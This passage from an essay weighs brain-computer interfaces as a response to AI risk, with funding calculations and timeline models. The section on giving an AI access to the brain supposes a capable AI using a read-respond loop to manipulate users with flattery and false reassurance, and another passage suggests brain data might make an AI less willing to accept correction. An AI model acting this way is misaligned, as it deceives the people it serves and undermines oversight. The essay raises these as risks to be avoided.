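The clusters are also too broad for a single rank to describe everything in them. One example in the reward-signal cluster is measuring the well-being of humanity by giving everyone a brain interface, which could take many decades. The same cluster covers what Zhang and colleagues did with ten volunteers and EEG caps.

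A working group that met later in 2023 may offer the more useful lesson. A summary from the Foresight Institute (2023) lists the group's obstacles as limited access to human data, limited funding, and a lack of testable hypotheses and experiments. Two of these three obstacles have little to do with device quality.

### Checking whether leaders mean it

Another suggestion is that brain reading could help governments agree to slow AI down. Each side might fear that the other will sign a treaty and then cheat, and would fear this less if a device could show that the other side's leader sincerely intended to comply. Such a device would not have to write to the brain, and only a few people would need to use it, so it could in principle be ready early.

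Suppose that one leader in ten intends to cheat, and that a brain-based lie detector is right 81% of the time, the same accuracy the EEG software had with pictures. Out of 1,000 leaders, it would flag 81 of the 100 cheats and 171 of the 900 honest ones, so only about a third of those flagged would be cheats. A pass would be more reliable. Only 19 of the 748 leaders who passed would be cheats, so passing would lower the chance that a leader intends to cheat from 10% to about 2.5%.

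That would be valuable if a leader couldn't fool the device, but the 81% comes from volunteers who had no reason to fool it. Since such software often works badly on new people, engineers would probably have to calibrate it on the leader, who could spoil the calibration. Both governments would also have to trust the equipment, and neither would want a rival to record its leader's brain.

Even a perfect detector would reveal only what a leader intends on the day of the test. The leader might change their mind, lose office or not know about a secret project. Inspectors who visit data centres can check what a country is doing, whoever is in charge. A government willing to let foreigners scan its leader's brain would probably accept such inspections too, and its rivals would learn more from them.

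### Giving an AI access to the brain

Some people think using brain interfaces to help with alignment addresses the wrong problem. A reply to *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment is hard because it is difficult to get an AI's thinking to aim at any chosen goal, not because AI would struggle to understand human values. An AI could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else. If the reply is right, better data about values would help little, though brain signals could still be useful as feedback during training.

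The same reply includes the objection that it is bad to give an unaligned AI access to a person's neural state. Even if the device only reads brain activity, the AI can influence the person because it usually decides what appears on their screen. In the picture experiment, the system showed an image, read the reaction and adjusted the next image. A much more capable system could use the same loop to find out which arguments, flattery or false reassurances make someone feel satisfied. An EEG cap may also reveal doubts that people could keep to themselves in conversation. Zander warns that social networks could exploit unconscious reactions to manipulate political opinions, and he doubts that regulation alone would prevent it.

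Developers can avoid the live loop by recording volunteers in a laboratory and training the AI on the data afterwards. This is safer for the volunteers, but what the AI learns may also apply to people who were never recorded. After training on three people's scans, Moussa and Toneva's models needed about a fifth as much data as the original models to predict new listeners' brain responses equally well. Predicting how a stranger's brain will respond to a story is useful for both understanding and manipulating people.

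More brain data can also weaken a safeguard. Some alignment researchers want AI systems to be unsure what people value, so that the systems have a reason to ask and to accept correction. A system that could predict a person accurately from brain data would have less reason to defer to them, which would be dangerous if it had mistaken the person's reactions for their values.

The safest use of brain signals may be to check an AI's work while keeping the signals out of its training. AI companies already train models partly on feedback from other AI models. This feedback is cheap, but the models giving it could share the flaws of the model they are meant to correct. A crude signal of fear or disgust from many volunteers might be more trustworthy. Researchers could compare the two kinds of feedback now, using EEG or even the skin sensors in a watch.

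## What the timelines imply for investing now

A brain interface that will probably arrive too late may still be worth funding. On the earlier illustrative numbers, an enhancing interface has about a 14% chance of being ready in time. To decide whether to invest, a funder also needs to know how much a given sum would raise that chance and what the same sum would achieve elsewhere.

### What extra spending buys

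Extra spending helps only if it makes an interface arrive in time that would otherwise have been late. For each possible deadline, the estimated benefit is the chance that the deadline falls then, times the chance the spending adds that an interface is ready by then, times the reduction in risk if one is. The value of the spending is the sum of these benefits across all possible deadlines.

Suppose again that the deadline falls in 2030, 2040 or 2055, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%. A large research programme that started now could do almost nothing by 2030. It might raise the chance that an interface is ready by 3 percentage points for 2040 and by 5 for 2055. The chance of arriving in time then rises by

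(0.40 × 0) + (0.30 × 0.03) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.009 + 0.015 = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. If an interface that arrives in time cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 20 points, the programme cuts it by 0.024 × 0.20, or about 0.5 points. These inputs are also invented, and the result changes a lot with a person's view of AI:

| Chances of a deadline in 2030, 2040 and 2055 | Added chance of arriving in time | Cut in the risk of catastrophe |
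|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.7 points | 0.14 points |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 2.4 points | 0.48 points |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 3.9 points | 0.78 points |

The calculation doesn't use the original 14%. If companies were certain to build the interface by 2040 anyway, it might well arrive in time, but a donor's money would add nothing. A neglected project with a 1% chance of success could be a much better use of money if a modest grant raised that chance to 3%.

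If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, cutting its probability by 0.48 percentage points would save about 38 million lives in expectation. Almost any project looks worthwhile by that standard, so it is more useful to compare the programme with other ways of reducing the same risk. Equally expensive alignment research would match the programme if it cut the risk by 0.48 points regardless of when the deadline fell. If the research helped only with a 2030 deadline, which has a 40% chance, it would have to cut the risk in that case by 1.2 points.

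The 20-point cut in risk is the weakest number in the example, because by 2055 alignment researchers would have had almost thirty more years and there might be less risk left for enhanced people to remove. If an interface cut the risk by only 10 points with a 2055 deadline, the programme's value would fall from 0.48 points to 0.33.

### Whether to start slow projects

In the main example, nearly two thirds of the programme's value comes from the 2055 deadline and none from the 2030 deadline. Slow work on enhancement is therefore a bet that AI will take a long time, as Shulman said of genetic enhancement.

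tsvibt, who wants much more work on human intelligence, accepts that it is slow but thinks people are wrong to drop it. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that it makes no sense to be more than about 80% sure that AGI will arrive within 15 years. Even for someone whose median date is less than 15 years away, he thinks, having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "like a percentage point or something".

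He doesn't show the calculation in the post, but a simple model gives a similar answer. Suppose the chance of reaching the deadline is the same every year, and there is a 50% chance of reaching it within 15 years. The chance that it is still ahead is then 15.7% after 40 years and 9.9% after 50, so the chance that it falls in between is 5.8%. Getting enhancement ten years sooner matters only in those cases. If enhancement cuts the risk by 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.058 × 0.20, or about 1.2 percentage points.

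| Years until an even chance of the deadline | Chance that it falls between years 40 and 50 | Cut in risk from enhancement in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.6 points |
| 15 | 5.8% | 1.2 points |
| 25 | 8.0% | 1.6 points |

tsvibt's estimate is thus reasonable for a median of 15 years but about twenty times too high for a median of five. Someone with a five-year median might still give late dates more weight than this model does, because if current methods fail to produce AGI, it could be a very long way off.

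His other argument is that people would still need "an out", some way to end up safe once a pause is over, though he agrees that slowing AI down is the top priority if AGI is close. He also thinks the prospect of more intelligent people would show that humanity doesn't have to risk everything on AGI to solve its problems. One reader doubted that this would persuade anyone. The reader said AI companies are building AGI because they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper, easier to control and available much sooner than smarter people, not because they fear a shortage of clever people. tsvibt said he was quite uncertain about this. The reader seems right about the companies, though voters and governments might be easier to persuade.

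Another reader accepted enhancement as a "secondary strategy", a hedge that deserves some money while most goes to alignment. tsvibt disagrees because he worked on alignment for about a decade and concluded that it is extremely hard and that more money "basically doesn't help at the moment". He would put the next dollar into a global ban on AGI research or into enhancement. Anyone who accepts this would need to compare the half point from the example with what the same money would do for a ban, which could help even with an early deadline. When pressed, tsvibt asked only that some people investigate whether enhancement deserves substantially more investment, which is less than the title of his post suggests.

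Among slow projects, tsvibt mostly favours reprogenetics, which would let parents choose or edit their future children's genes, over brain interfaces. He prefers it because researchers can already observe how genes and abilities are correlated in people, whereas nobody has comparable data on a new kind of implant. For implants with millions of connections, he writes that he doesn't know how to speed up the work and assumes Neuralink is already doing it well enough. He is keener on linking two people's brains, because that might need far fewer connections.

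Unlike reprogenetics, interfaces could work in adults, so nobody would have to wait about twenty years for children to grow up, and the people affected could decide for themselves. Several readers of *New cause area* objected to any form of genetic selection because of its association with eugenics and racism. One feared that a country that used it would come to despise a neighbour that didn't. When another reader suggested also working on methods for adults, tsvibt replied that several might be possible, but that all were speculative and hard to accelerate, and some were dangerous.

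The boldest argument for interfaces in 2026 came from a writer on LessWrong who believes that no existing alignment method will work on superintelligence. The writer wants interfaces that would make someone three to six standard deviations better than the most capable people alive at the kinds of thinking that bear on existential risk. Such a person might negotiate a pause in AI development or find a mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction. The writer also thinks that learning new skills is probably the easiest mental ability for an interface to improve.

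This plan needs only a few users, which makes it easier than Musk's. But the more powerful the enhancement, the less likely it is to be ready. Suppose success would cut the risk by 60 points instead of 20, while the same spending raised the chance of readiness by only 0.3 points for 2040 and 0.5 for 2055. The programme's expected reduction in risk would then be 0.0024 × 0.60, or about 0.14 points, less than a third of the original figure. The plan depends on engineering that the writer promised to explain in later posts.

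niplav compares interfaces with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Effective altruists often judge a charity by whether it does more good than GiveDirectly, which simply gives cash to poor people. niplav proposes interpretability as the equivalent for alignment, since it is reasonably tractable, likely to help in many scenarios and able to absorb a lot of effort before returns fall much. Work on brain interfaces arguably doesn't meet that standard. Collecting the arguments did make niplav more favourable to it, raising the value of such research by a factor of perhaps 1.5, though niplav hadn't thought much about the number.

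Interpretability is a good benchmark for spending on brain-computer interfaces, because the same money could fund either field. It is less useful for deciding where people should work, because a surgeon or a specialist in electrode materials can't easily switch to studying neural networks. Interface work mostly employs biologists and medical engineers whom AI safety organisations wouldn't otherwise employ, so it takes fewer people away from alignment research than its headcount suggests.

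Participants in the January 2023 workshop on neurotechnology and alignment leaned towards exploring many approaches, since they thought too little was known about each to justify putting everything into one, such as whole brain emulation, which might prove impossible. They also wanted a closer look at the trade-offs before anyone moved substantial resources between approaches.

A donor trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible should fund whatever reduces it most per dollar. Such a donor doesn't share a saver's reason to diversify, which is to avoid ruin if every investment fails together. Spreading grants can still make sense, because the first small grants in a neglected area usually achieve more than later ones, and donors learn from them whether the area deserves more. That justifies cheap experiments on brain interfaces, but not a large programme.

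### What a donor can add to company spending

Companies such as Neuralink and Merge Labs have already raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022 Milan Cvitkovic and colleagues estimated that the world spent about $4 billion a year on developing neurotechnology for the brain and spinal cord, not counting drugs, though they wouldn't have been surprised to be wrong by half in either direction. A donor who gave $10 million a year would add 0.25% to the estimated total. If research sped up in proportion to spending, a project that would have taken 30 years would finish about four weeks early.

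A donor can make a difference only by funding work that companies neglect. Cvitkovic and colleagues found plenty of such work, because almost nobody in the field was trying to influence which neurotechnologies came first. They proposed "differential neurotechnology development", or building the most beneficial or risk-reducing devices before the others.

The idea comes from a principle in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's main arguments, summarizes it as slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Someone who applies the principle to brain interfaces can judge each technology separately, for example by supporting a scanner that reads moral judgements from volunteers while opposing an implant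 that changes what people want.

Cvitkovic and colleagues suggested several things to fund:

| Project | Cost, as estimated in 2022 | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and studies of which devices would help | Under $100,000 at first | Where later money goes |
| A patent pool, through which inventors share rights | Under $100,000 to start | Whether one company can block a safer device |
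| Open-source software and groups of trial volunteers | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | How openly and quickly others can work |
| New companies or research organisations | Up to millions of dollars a year for each project | Whether anyone builds a device with no obvious market |

Trial volunteers are important because companies developing treatments recruit patients, while enhancement researchers have to find healthy people willing to take part. Patents matter more in neurotechnology than in AI, where algorithms are hard to own, because a neurotechnology company can buy a rival's patents and leave them unused.

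The timing is less encouraging. Cvitkovic and colleagues looked at how long earlier technologies took to go from a first demonstration in people to regular use, and settled on an average of 30 years, give or take 20. Deep brain stimulators took about 40 years, half of them spent waiting for evidence that would satisfy the FDA. Cochlear implants took around 50, only about 15 of them after approval. The researchers thought it would be unprecedented for a neurotechnology to spread widely in less than ten years.

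By that measure, therapeutic implants would normally come into regular use around 2034, 30 years after a paralysed man controlled an artificial hand through an array of electrodes in 2004. No one has yet demonstrated an enhancing implant. If someone first did so in 2030, wide use would normally follow around 2060, and in 2040 at the earliest.

Devices that need only a few users could matter sooner. Cvitkovic and colleagues thought that with a concerted effort, technologies already in development might help with AI safety between 2032 and 2042. Their leading candidate was ultrasound imaging, whose prototypes were about ten times better than fMRI in detail, speed and sensitivity. They also imagined that AI chip sellers could use accurate lie detectors to screen out customers planning to build dangerous systems. Such screening would have the same weaknesses as using lie detectors for treaties.

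It is hard to know which technologies are safer. A device that only reads from the brain gives an AI less power over its user, but AI developers could learn better algorithms from the recordings. A technology that increased empathy might make people more cooperative, or it might make a society too tolerant of those who exploit it. Cvitkovic and colleagues acknowledge that general speculation about such trade-offs has limited value. This is a good reason to fund the cheap studies at the top of the table before anything at the bottom.

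Donors who only want people to be more intelligent have a cheaper option. One reader of *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead in products such as paint, can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. tsvibt said that, if true, this work should be a high priority, but it wouldn't produce the exceptionally able people he thinks humanity lacks.

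### Smarter people might build AI faster

The calculation so far assumes that an interface in the right hands would reduce the risk. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) reported that several people had asked him whether more intelligent people would simply build dangerous AI sooner. He had always taken for granted that more brainpower was good. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he collected every reason he could find to think otherwise. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him pause.

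He divides research on AI capabilities into two kinds. One scales up proven ideas, which takes huge data centres and a lot of money. The other is the search for new ideas, which takes little more than clever people and ordinary computers. Enhancement would directly speed up the second kind more, because it depends more on hard thinking. Governments would also find the second kind harder to regulate, because they can't detect researchers' conversations the way they can detect a data centre.

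Laws and treaties depend less on brilliant ideas than research does. Campaigners have to explain the danger to many people, and politicians need time to absorb it and negotiate. Suppose AI will become dangerous in 10 years, solving alignment would take 15, and governments need 8 to agree on effective rules. The rules would arrive in time, but the alignment solution would not. If enhancement then doubles the speed of both AI and alignment research but doesn't speed up politics, AI becomes dangerous in 5 years, before either the alignment solution, which takes 7.5 years, or the rules, which still take 8.

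tsvibt also suspects that alignment makes poorer use of extra brainpower. Capabilities researchers can try many things at once, see quickly what works and combine the results. Progress in alignment more often consists of learning why an approach can't work, and each researcher has to understand the earlier failures before contributing. A few extraordinarily able people might help alignment greatly, while a large number of slightly cleverer people would mainly help capabilities. This is bad news for brain interfaces in particular, because the first ones to enhance anyone would probably do so only slightly.

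In chapter 14, Bostrom argues that speeding up everything equally would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order. Enhancement matters only if it speeds up some things more than others. He also distinguishes dangers that grow with time, such as asteroid strikes, from those that come with a single step, such as the creation of superintelligence. For the second kind, how well prepared we are when the step comes matters more than how late it comes.

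He is hopeful because enhancement could make people better able to work out how to control a superintelligence. Engineers can improve AI by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt at controlling something more intelligent than they are. That requires foresight, which better thinking should improve. The counterargument is that enhanced people are themselves a step toward superintelligence.

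Bostrom and tsvibt disagree less than it seems. Both think alignment needs unusually good thinking, and tsvibt mostly worries about enhancement that is weak and available to everyone. He assumes open access because he thinks restricting enhancement to good people would be impractical and ethically fraught. niplav considers a case where a company that cares about alignment gets far ahead and supplies its devices only to organisations that work on it. That could favour safety, but the company would have to turn away most of its customers.

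In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader who supposed his IQ was 145 estimated that 11 million people were more intelligent than he was, which later corrections lowered to between 1 and 7.5 million. Almost none of them work on AI risk, and he inferred that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with choosing the right problems. The inference is weak because almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk, so the share could be a hundred times higher among very intelligent people and still be tiny. Another reader took the opposite view, that people are barely intelligent enough to have technology at all, so raising the average by even 20 or 30 IQ points might make a significant difference. But he guessed that such a gain was about 50 years away, and that superintelligence would take 30 years at most.

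The same concern applies to technologies other than AI. According to Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that enhancement would speed up science in general, which would help malicious people make weapons of mass destruction.

If a timely interface has a 70% chance of cutting the risk by 20 points and a 30% chance of raising it by 20, the average benefit falls to 8 points, and the programme's value drops from 0.48 points to 0.19. At even odds, its value is zero. Research on brains could also give AI developers ideas long before any interface is ready, and that harm would count even if the deadline came in 2030. A side effect that raised the overall risk by half a point would cancel the benefit in the main example.

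### Interfaces in the hands of a dictator

niplav cites a 2020 essay that raises a danger unrelated to AI. Dictatorships often fall because people hide their disloyalty until they have a chance to act on it. A device that reads the brain could expose them, and one that writes to it could punish a disloyal thought or prevent the anger that leads to revolt. With nuclear weapons to deter invasion, such a regime might last indefinitely. Democracies would still occasionally collapse into dictatorship, but dictatorships would no longer turn back into democracies.

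The essay gives a deliberately cautious estimate for the next hundred years. It puts the chance that someone develops suitable devices and they become popular at 70%, the chance that some governments then use them for control at 30%, and the chance that this kind of rule spreads across the world at 5%. It allows 90% for the regime reaching everyone and another 90% for its lasting indefinitely:

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0085,

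or a little under 1%. Less cautious inputs give 5.4%. For comparison, the essay takes an estimate by the economist Bryan Caplan of a 5% chance of lasting global totalitarianism within a thousand years, and spreads it evenly to get 0.5% a century.

None of the five inputs comes from data, and the 5% estimate for global spread affects the result most. The essay also relies partly on a 2011 survey in which 64% of brain-interface researchers expected brain-controlled prostheses to be on sale within ten years. That was too optimistic, which is a reason to expect the danger to come later too. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and governments already demand data from technology companies.

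A programme that brought interfaces forward by five years would add roughly five years of exposure to this danger. If the risk is 1% a century and spread evenly, those years add 0.05 percentage points of risk, about a tenth of the benefit in the main example. At 5.4% a century, they add 0.27 points, more than half of the benefit. An interface that arrives in 2060 may be too late to help with AI, but a dictator could still use it if people remain in charge.

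This danger also complicates the advice to favour devices that only read from the brain. They are safer for someone connected to an untrustworthy AI, but they would still give a secret police force what it needs. Whether a device is safe may then depend on who holds the recordings. Laws could help, such as the protections for the brain that Chile added to its constitution in 2021, but they would do little in a country whose government wanted the data.

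Private owners of the technology could be a danger too. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* points out that anyone with the resources to develop a powerful enhancement is probably already much more influential than most people. Unlike an AI confined to a laboratory, they can talk to anyone and act in the world from the start.

### Where to put money or a career

For a donor whose only aim is to reduce the risk from AI, brain interfaces deserve small, specific grants. The best candidates are careful forecasts of when enhancement might arrive, tests of whether brain signals from existing devices make AI safer, and work on keeping brain recordings private. These are all cheap and would produce results within a few years. Paying for better electrodes makes little sense while companies spend hundreds of millions on them. That could change if someone showed that an interface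 gave healthy people a real mental gain, or if governments agreed to a long halt in AI development, which would make it much more likely that advanced AI arrives late.

A donor more confident in late deadlines could reasonably go further. tsvibt guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. If that sum bought the ten-year acceleration he values at about a percentage point, it would be hard to find a better use of the money. No one has offered a comparable cost estimate for interfaces used for enhancement, so a donor can't yet tell whether they would be a better buy.

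Private investors face a different decision, because their returns depend on sales. An implant that restores speech can make money whether or not it affects AI, and in the United States insurers usually pay for a device once the FDA has approved it. The lateness argument is therefore no reason to avoid shares in implant companies, though it is a reason to doubt any company that presents its product as protection against superintelligence. For investors who expect AGI soon, another risk is that it might help a newcomer overtake today's designs before those designs have earned back their costs.

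Governments have good reasons to fund brain research that have nothing to do with AI. Cvitkovic and colleagues calculated that neurological and psychiatric disorders cause about 21% of the world's burden of disease. A health ministry can justify support for implants on those grounds alone, and any help with AI would be a bonus. Unlike donors, governments can also slow AI down, decide who may demand brain recordings, and require that devices meant only to read from the brain can't write to it. It would be a mistake for them to worry less about AI because citizens might one day be able to merge with it.

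A student has only one career and can't spread it across many projects. If they start a doctorate in 2026 and finish in 2032, the probabilities in the main example imply a 40% chance that the deadline will pass before they begin independent work. If the student's main goal is to reduce AI risk, and they would be about equally good at either, working directly on AI safety or policy is the better choice. The answer may differ for someone who already has rare skills in neural engineering, since switching would mean giving up years of progress, and tsvibt invites experts in brain interfaces to get in touch about projects.

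Students who are unsure whether to work on brain-computer interfaces or AI safety can learn skills that both fields use. Decoding brain signals is largely machine learning, and a person who has spent three years on it could move to AI safety much more easily than someone who has spent those years perfecting a surgical technique. Someone who wants to help paralysed people speak has good reason to work on interfaces even if they arrive too late to affect AI risk.
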